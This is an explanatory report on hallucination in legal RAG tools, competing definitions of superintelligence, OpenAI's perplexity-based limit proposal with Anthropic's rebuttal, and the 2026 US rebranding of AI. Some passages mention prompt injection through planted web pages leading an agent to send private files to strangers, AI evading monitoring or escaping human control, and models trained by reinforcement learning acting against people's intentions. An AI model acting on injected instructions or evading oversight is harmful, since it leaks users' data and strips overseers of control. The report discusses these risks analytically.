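All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down mostly by not giving a full answer. Excluding incomplete responses, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. When the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to include something false.

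Many of the errors came with real citations. Lexis+ AI, when asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, named a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often even when the retrieved documents were relevant. Retrieval is hard in law because an overturned judgment can match a question's wording as closely as the judgment that replaced it.

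### How the companies responded

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. In a statement reproduced by Price (2024) in *New Findings*, Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for the questions. The company gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and when they tested it, it hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

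Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. He suggested that the study included kinds of question that customers rarely ask. The researchers had chosen difficult questions on purpose, and they state that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use, so the study doesn't show that Westlaw would give one false answer in three in ordinary work. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't justify the claim that RAG had nearly eliminated hallucination, especially since the tools also made many errors on the general research questions. Outsiders couldn't check the 90% figure because the vendors kept their test data private, according to a blog quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

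LexisNexis pointed out that it had since released a new version. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The following year, LexisNexis (2025) listed ways the product "reduces" the risk of hallucination.

The two sides also disagreed about the word "hallucination". Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferred "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrication. A company that uses this narrow meaning can truthfully report far fewer hallucinations than Magesh and colleagues would find in the same answers.

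### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Both companies have replaced the products in the study, so its percentages are out of date. Newer tests mostly show more accurate answers, but citations remain a problem.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT with web search and to three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The specialist products scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist products scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it often answered from its training, and sometimes received partial credit. All four products scored higher overall than lawyers working without generative AI, although the lawyers' shorter answers may have lowered their scores. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. Vendors could also withdraw before publication,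 so the results may overstate the industry's performance.

Short factual questions are easier still. GPT-5 with web search correctly answered 95.1% of those in the SimpleQA test, according to *HalluHard* (2026). The paper also cites an earlier estimate by Wei and colleagues that about 3% of the test's entries are wrong. Models therefore have little room to improve on SimpleQA, and researchers need harder tests.

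An answer can be accurate even when its sources don't support it. In an analysis for the New York Times, the AI company Oumi checked the AI Overviews (the generated answers at the top of Google's results) for 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes". The exact figures are uncertain because Oumi used AI models as graders, including one of its own, and adjusted the results after people checked a sample of the grades. Still, readers who clicked the links would often have been unable to confirm a correct answer.

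Web search hasn't eliminated invented sources either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* found that models with web search fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. Tests that check only whether sources support the answers can miss nonexistent sources.

A real citation can still mislead. In *United States of America v. John C. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, examined briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer AI tool. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court became suspicious partly because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs cited real legal authorities but attached false quotations to them. The judges held that the lawyer should have checked them, whatever tool he used.

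Such cases are becoming more common. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools, so it doesn't measure how often RAG fails. Growing use of AI would also raise the count even if the tools were improving.

AI can help check citations, but it makes mistakes of its own. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of them, but missed subtle errors more often than obvious ones. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong.

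These studies use different questions and definitions, so the gap between the Stanford figures and Vals AI's doesn't measure progress. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this criticism of legal AI research in general.

### What a reader can infer from the label

If a company says its product uses RAG, a reader can infer that the product can draw on documents outside the model's training data. Its answers may therefore be more up to date, and users may be able to check its sources. The label doesn't specify which documents the product searches, who can change them, or whether the model must stick to them.

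The retrieved documents may be the wrong ones for the question, and *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* found that models tend to answer from them anyway. In law, even an accurate quotation from a real judgment may not settle the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must also apply to the right place, date and court.

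Someone may also plant a document to influence a system's answers, and if the system searches the open web, anyone with a blog can try. Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026), a newsletter item, reports that people could manipulate AI Overviews with self-published posts. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in Oumi's analysis, and almost anyone can post on either. A planted document might contain a false claim or, in a prompt injection, instructions to the model. A hospital whose system searches only its own handbook faces less risk from strangers, but it still has to control who can edit the handbook.

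Searching private documents creates a different risk, that the model could reveal them to people who aren't allowed to see them. Lexis+ AI can search a law firm's internal files, and a hospital might connect its chatbot to personnel records as well as the handbook. The software then needs to check each user's permissions before it retrieves anything, because the model can't reveal a record it never received. The risk is greater if an agent can search private files, read public web pages and send messages, because an instruction planted on a web page could lead it to send private information to a stranger.

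## What researchers mean by artificial superintelligence

Whether a system is superintelligent depends on how it compares with people, unlike whether it uses RAG, which depends on how its software works. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about which people a superintelligence must surpass, at what, and by how much. A definition could also require it to act autonomously or improve itself, but the best-known ones don't.

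### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he described an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

This strict standard requires a machine to beat the best physicist at physics, the best novelist at writing novels and the best negotiator at negotiating, all by a wide margin. A machine that did all this would still not qualify if it wrote slightly worse jokes than the best comedian.

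Good argued that self-improvement would follow from ultraintelligence, though he didn't make it part of the definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he predicted an "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

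The definition alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the gains could shrink with each generation. If each generation of machines is 10% better than the last, ten generations make them 2.6 times as good. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether AI will speed up research faster than further progress becomes harder. It describes self-improvement as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, along with larger versions of current systems, new methods, and large groups of agents working together.

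### Bostrom's definitions and three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed Good's standard slightly. In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he described an intellect that is much smarter than even the best human minds in "practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. "Practically every" means that a system could qualify even if humans were still better in a few fields, such as comedy. Bostrom argued that such a system would exist within the first third of the 21st century.

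In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". He also distinguished three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would get through a year of continuous thought in about 53 minutes.
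- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of anything that exists now.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The usual comparison is between people and chimpanzees, since no number of chimpanzees would ever prove a theorem.

A speed superintelligence could finish a decade of weapons research before anybody noticed, even if it never produced an idea that a clever person couldn't eventually have. Many people wouldn't call such a system "smarter".

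Organisations already have some of the advantages of a collective mind. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of the American retailer Target stopping someone from taking chewing gum. The company reacts no faster than one person would, because a single employee has to react. But it was probably much smarter than any individual at designing the procedures and incentives that put that employee in the right place, which may have taken months or years.

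Genewein and colleagues point out that people can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, and that the copies can share new experience quickly. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run more copies of each current AI system than there are people on Earth.

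### Definitions from 2023 to 2026

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, ranks systems from "No AI" to "Superhuman" and defines most of the levels by percentiles. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale has separate categories for narrow and general systems, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A system that is both superhuman and general counts as ASI, even if it only slightly outperforms the best person.

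In the proposal, autonomy has its own scale, from tool to agent. A general system could therefore be superhuman while people use it only as a tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They divide intelligence into prediction (working out what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome). A superintelligence, in their sense, is much more capable than any human at almost every problem of either kind, as long as the problem leaves room for improvement. Noughts and crosses doesn't, because a careful child can play it perfectly.

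The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

"Outperform all humans" can mean outperforming each person individually, as a chess program does, or outperforming everyone working together. The second is far harder in fields such as medicine, where no single person knows more than a small part of what the profession knows. The Statement's wording fits the first meaning better but doesn't exclude the second.

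Genewein and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining ASI as a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They describe this as similar to the top of the 2023 scale, except that the system has to beat groups of experts instead of individuals. A single ASI could consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

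To make the standard concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task, which experts limited to 2010 technology couldn't do in ten years.

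Genewein and colleagues also considered defining an ASI as a system that performs almost identically with and without the help of a large group of people. They rejected this definition partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people may keep contributing something useful long after AI systems have overtaken them. They also thought it might suggest that people had become obsolete, even though a system still needs people to decide which results are worth having.

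### The definitions compared

| Definition | Whom it must beat | By how much | At what | Is autonomy or self-improvement required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest person | Far | All intellectual activities | No, but self-improvement is expected to follow |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much | Practically every field | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest | No |
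| *Levels of AGI*, 2023 | Every person | Any margin | A wide range of non-physical tasks | No, autonomy has its own scale |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any person | Much | Almost all prediction and steering | Must be able to steer, but needn't improve itself |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large groups of experts | Reliably, and perhaps ten times faster | Virtually all tasks | No |

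Whether a definition compares AI with individuals or with organisations probably matters most for risk. People defend themselves through organisations such as governments, companies and police forces, and a system that could outwit any individual might still lose to an intelligence agency with thousands of staff. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that system a superintelligence if it were much better than any individual at nearly everything, while Genewein and colleagues would not. The definition used by Genewein and colleagues is a better guide to when human institutions might fail against an AI system. But a safety rule that applied only from that point would come too late to prevent much of the danger.

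How far a system outperforms people affects how well they can supervise it. If a system is slightly better than the best accountants, they can probably still follow its work and notice a suspicious transfer. If it is as far ahead of them as they are of a child, they may have to trust its work without being able to check it. *Levels of AGI* would put both systems at the same level.

A system can also be dangerous without being as broadly capable as all these definitions require. One that surpassed everyone at breaking into computers and deceiving people could do enormous harm even if it were bad at geometry and at writing novels.

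None of the definitions requires a system to act without human approval. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Whether it happens depends on the system's goals and what it can access, as well as on its ability. A superintelligence that only answered questions would be easier to contain than one with a bank account and an internet connection. But it may not stay limited to answering questions, because developers can turn such a model into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. A person who follows a superintelligent adviser's every suggestion also isn't usefully supervising it.

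### Whether the systems of late 2026 qualify

By late 2026, AI systems had done things that no person or research group had managed. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary user extra privileges.

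Models of the same generation still guess when they lack the facts, and METR found them weak at designing research and judging philosophical arguments.

A model with these weaknesses does not meet Good's definition, which allows no exceptions. A person asked for the birthplace of an obscure 18th-century bishop can say "I don't know". A model that outputs a made-up town has done worse at one intellectual activity, even if it can correctly state far more facts than the person can.

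Bostrom's definition, Yudkowsky and Soares's, and the Statement's all allow some exceptions. Wrong guesses alone might not disqualify a system that was far ahead of everyone in other areas. But current systems also fall short in judging arguments and designing research. Both are large parts of intellectual work and affect many fields, so it is hard to count them among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Current systems therefore probably don't meet these definitions.

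Current AI systems don't meet the definition in *From AGI to ASI* either, although they come close on individual problems. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for generations, and an AI system got further on the forced version of the problem than the whole field had. The comparison with the definition isn't exact, because nobody ever assigned tens of thousands of experts to the problem full-time for ten years. The result is still evidence that a system can outperform a large group of specialists at one task while doing worse than a single competent person at another.

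*Levels of AGI* doesn't list the tasks for the top level of its scale, so it is impossible to decide whether current systems reach it. The best models might beat everyone on one list of a hundred varied tasks, from algebra to translation, but they would fail on another that included research design and philosophy. Both lists would cover "a wide range". The narrow version of the level is much easier to meet. Genewein and colleagues count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as superhuman in a single domain.

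It is also hard to tell whether current AI meets Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence. The definition requires vast superiority in "many very general domains", rather than in virtually all of them, and thousands of copies of a model working together might qualify in mathematics and programming. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with the best existing organisations, such as companies or universities, on the same work under the same conditions. Speed superintelligence is easier to rule out, because models read and write far faster than people but can't yet do everything a human mind can.

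Some conditions for superintelligence may never have a clear test. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician fully understands, so a system could demonstrate superhuman ability in mathematics even when people can't judge the work. No such check exists for "general wisdom", which Bostrom included in his 1998 definition. If a system gave better advice than the wisest person alive, many people might think it was wrong.

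### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence isn't a single dimension. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but people don't consider squirrels smarter than humans. On this view, minds have different combinations of abilities and can't be ranked on one scale from mice to Einstein to a superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly discusses several dimensions of "artificial multiple intelligences".

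The uneven abilities of current systems support Kelly's view. A model that can settle a conjecture but can't detect gaps in its own knowledge is hard to place on a single scale of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system's abilities may be "jagged" compared with a person's, and that progress may also be uneven.

But most definitions of ASI don't require ranking intelligence on a single scale. If one runner is faster than another at every distance, she is the better runner, regardless of how much each distance counts. Similarly, a system that beat every person at every task would surpass humans no matter how many kinds of intelligence there are. This argument works best for Good's definition. It works less well for definitions that use "virtually all", because someone then has to decide how many exceptions are acceptable and whether losing at philosophy matters as much as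 losing at crosswords.

A more ambitious reply is to define a single scale mathematically. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could simulate and gives simpler tasks more weight:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, and *V*(π, μ) is the system's expected performance on that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ is a sum over all tasks. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task, and each extra bit halves the task's weight in the sum.

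Suppose there were only two tasks, a maze with a one-bit description and a card game with a two-bit description. Their weights are then 1/2 and 1/4. System A scores 0.9 on the maze and 0.3 on the card game, while System B scores 0.5 and 0.9.

- **System A:** 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.525
- **System B:** 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.475

System A scores higher. But the length of a description depends on the programming language. In a language where the card game has the shorter description, the weights swap, and System B scores higher, by 0.575 to 0.375. So the formula produces a single scale only after someone has chosen a language, and Kelly could fairly object that the result depends heavily on that choice. If System A had been better at both tasks, it would have scored higher in either language.

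Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Genewein and colleagues use it only to argue that general ability can vary continuously from human level upwards, and that the exact thresholds for AGI and ASI matter less if the two are far apart. This use is reasonable in a paper about how AI might develop, but it wouldn't help a court or an inspector decide whether a system is superintelligent.

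Another reply is empirical: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and much the same is true of AI models. Researchers can therefore combine many tests into one number, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index can rank models well but may not be reliable for comparing them with people, because most leading models learn in broadly similar ways and have similar strengths, while a person may find a test easy that every model finds hard, or the reverse.

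Kelly's objection is strongest against statements such as "this model is twice as smart as a human". It doesn't rule out AI surpassing people at everything that matters, or show that a system with uneven abilities is safe. A system that can plan an attack on a power grid is dangerous even if its abilities can't be reduced to one number.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI nevertheless proposed comparing models by a single number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of what AI systems can do comes from training them to predict a very large amount of text. He suggested that companies compare their models' perplexity and use the result in shared safety standards.

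To measure perplexity, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, the formula is:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a text has two tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39, using natural logarithms, and the perplexity is 4. The model would have scored the same by giving equal probability to four possibilities for each token. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and lower is better.

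According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test. A model that scored about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expected further "transformative" abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each limit. In this proposal, superintelligence is a range above human ability rather than a single threshold, so the question is how far into that range companies should go.

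Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read their post as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

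Perplexity has an advantage over exams, which models may outgrow within months. There is always more text to predict, and no model can predict it perfectly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits around.

But a lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose two models each answer two questions, with two possible answers per question. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 both times, so it gets both right, with a perplexity of 1.96. The other gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.59 because its high confidence on the first question outweighs its mistake on the second. This matters less over a large amount of text, and better predictors tend to be more capable.

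The larger problem is that perplexity measures how well models predict text, not how they compare with people. Using it to limit how far AI surpasses humans requires placing humans on the same scale. Testing people directly doesn't help, because they are bad at guessing the next token. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, even fairly small language models did better than people at this, and nobody would have called those models superintelligent. Researchers could instead find the perplexity at which models match people at useful work such as writing or mathematics, but that point would differ between kinds of work, which is Kelly's objection again.

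It is also hard to predict which abilities a given score will correspond to. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A limit of 0.70 would be precise, but whoever set it wouldn't know which abilities they were permitting.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with figures for his own company's models. He praised OpenAI for publishing data that companies rarely share. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

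Pretraining loss misses much of what makes current models capable because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The table shows the figures from Kaplan's post for four OpenAI models, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher is better.

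| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

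Kaplan concluded that loss can usually put a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is probably capable, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable after further training. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it has to guarantee that models stay below some level of ability.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Kaplan warned that companies could also get around the limit at almost no cost by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. For example, a company might train less on the kind of text in the test.

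Finally, a limit on pretraining might encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Outside observers had noticed some of the same weaknesses. Before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. According to Faisal, Kaplan said this dependence meant people could compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. An industry-wide limit would therefore need a common test or a separate number for each company.

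These are good reasons not to use loss alone, but it is still useful. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply. That is useful to know because a stronger pretrained model gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI had acknowledged that its test used only a small amount of text.

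In addition to loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted independent auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders can't test models that a company uses only internally.

A capability index has no human reference point either, so it can't show how far a model surpasses people. The other two measures aren't meant to show this. Tests of whether a model can evade monitoring show whether people can still supervise it, and the speed of AI research is close to a direct measure of the process Good described in 1965. OpenAI's proposal partly relies on a similar idea. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which companies could test without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

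## "Superintelligence" as a company and government label

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, by which they meant a level of ability that companies should approach with care. Others were already using the word for things that existed. From 2023, companies put it in the names of research teams, start-ups and planned products, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump made it the US government's name for all AI.

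### How four companies used the word

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They warned that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and thought it might arrive within the decade. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. In a note, they said they chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of ability. Their only indication of how much higher was the phrase "much smarter than us", and they didn't explain how anyone would recognise it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever resigned.

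A month later Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their launch statement promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant safe in the way nuclear power stations should be safe, rather than moderated for offensive content. But the founders did not say how capable the product had to be or what would show that it was safe. They had ruled out selling anything else first, so it was unclear when the company would have a product. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025.

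Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025, a month after the company set up its Meta Superintelligence Labs division. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and described an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals, make things and be better friends, partly through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. The letter did not define superintelligence, but on an earnings call the same day Zuckerberg said Meta meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

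That standard is about as strict as Good's from 1965, and it fits the letter badly, because an assistant could remind someone of a friend's birthday without surpassing anyone at physics. If it did surpass its owner in every way, the owner would need a way to stay in charge of it, and two owners with opposed goals would face a further problem. The letter mentions new safety concerns but doesn't work through either case. *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg made the argument again in August 2026, warning that concentrated AI power threatens individuals. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since been much more pessimistic. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter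 and more capable than humans in every field".

Microsoft dropped the requirement that a superintelligence be general. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, described "incredibly advanced AI capabilities" that always serve people. These systems would tend to specialise in one field and would work within limits, with little autonomy. His main example was "medical superintelligence". A Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult cases from a medical journal, while experienced doctors, working without colleagues or reference books, managed about 20%.

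Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence includes human control, so a system that escaped that control would not qualify, however capable it was. The definition states clearly what Microsoft wants to build, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a given system will stay under control, and the name is no evidence that it will.

### From a speech to an executive order

Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence" in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that he wanted official documents to use the new name. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke to the UN Security Council about the administration's approach to "SI". At that stage, the president had said he wanted the change, and some officials had started to adopt it.

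Trump also held a poll on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". Those were the only two options, so the poll didn't test whether his followers preferred either term to "artificial intelligence".

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

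The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing federal statute counts as artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The definition doesn't require any particular level of ability, so it probably covers a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk, and a streaming service's film recommender, along with the most capable models in the world.

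Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the statute. Only Congress can change the statute. A law that only swapped the names would leave the same programs covered. A definition with a real threshold would be a bigger change. Laws that fund AI research or set up work on AI standards depend on the present wording, and they might no longer cover some ordinary software.

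On the day of the order, Trump met technology executives at the White House. They agreed to voluntary safety standards, including independent audits and safeguards to keep AI systems from hacking other systems, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Trump then posted two pages on Truth Social. Stanciuc writes that the second had Trump's signature and those of six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and Zuckerberg.

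An executive order needs only the president's signature, and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the six executives signed a separate accord. Amodei's name on that accord is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has given up the term "AI".

In early October Trump went further, saying on Truth Social that anyone who still used the term "artificial intelligence" was "the enemy". The remark had no legal force. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’* that the order binds only agencies, and that courts limit how far a president can pressure companies and the press.

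### Who adopted the name and who refused

Federal officials have mostly complied, but not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that calls an agreement on supply chains the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names. The White House page that carries the order has menu links to "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

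Some large companies took up the name within weeks. Musk used "SI" on a Tesla call on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and IBM put "SI" in their earnings releases, according to a Yahoo Finance post cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026). The article calls this a coordinated shift that will help the companies justify their next round of spending. It may well help them, but the timing doesn't show that they coordinated, since companies report their results in the same few weeks every quarter and all three had just seen the same order. The change was also small for Meta, which had been promising personal superintelligence for more than a year.

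OpenAI's leaders kept using "superintelligence" in the older sense. Two months after Brockman signed the accord, he and Altman were still writing that companies should limit superintelligence, which would be odd if the word included tools such as spam filters.

The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one of his own that keeps "artificial intelligence" in state documents "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress wouldn't use "SI" as the name for the whole field either. He made an exception for a large language model that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or was close to it.

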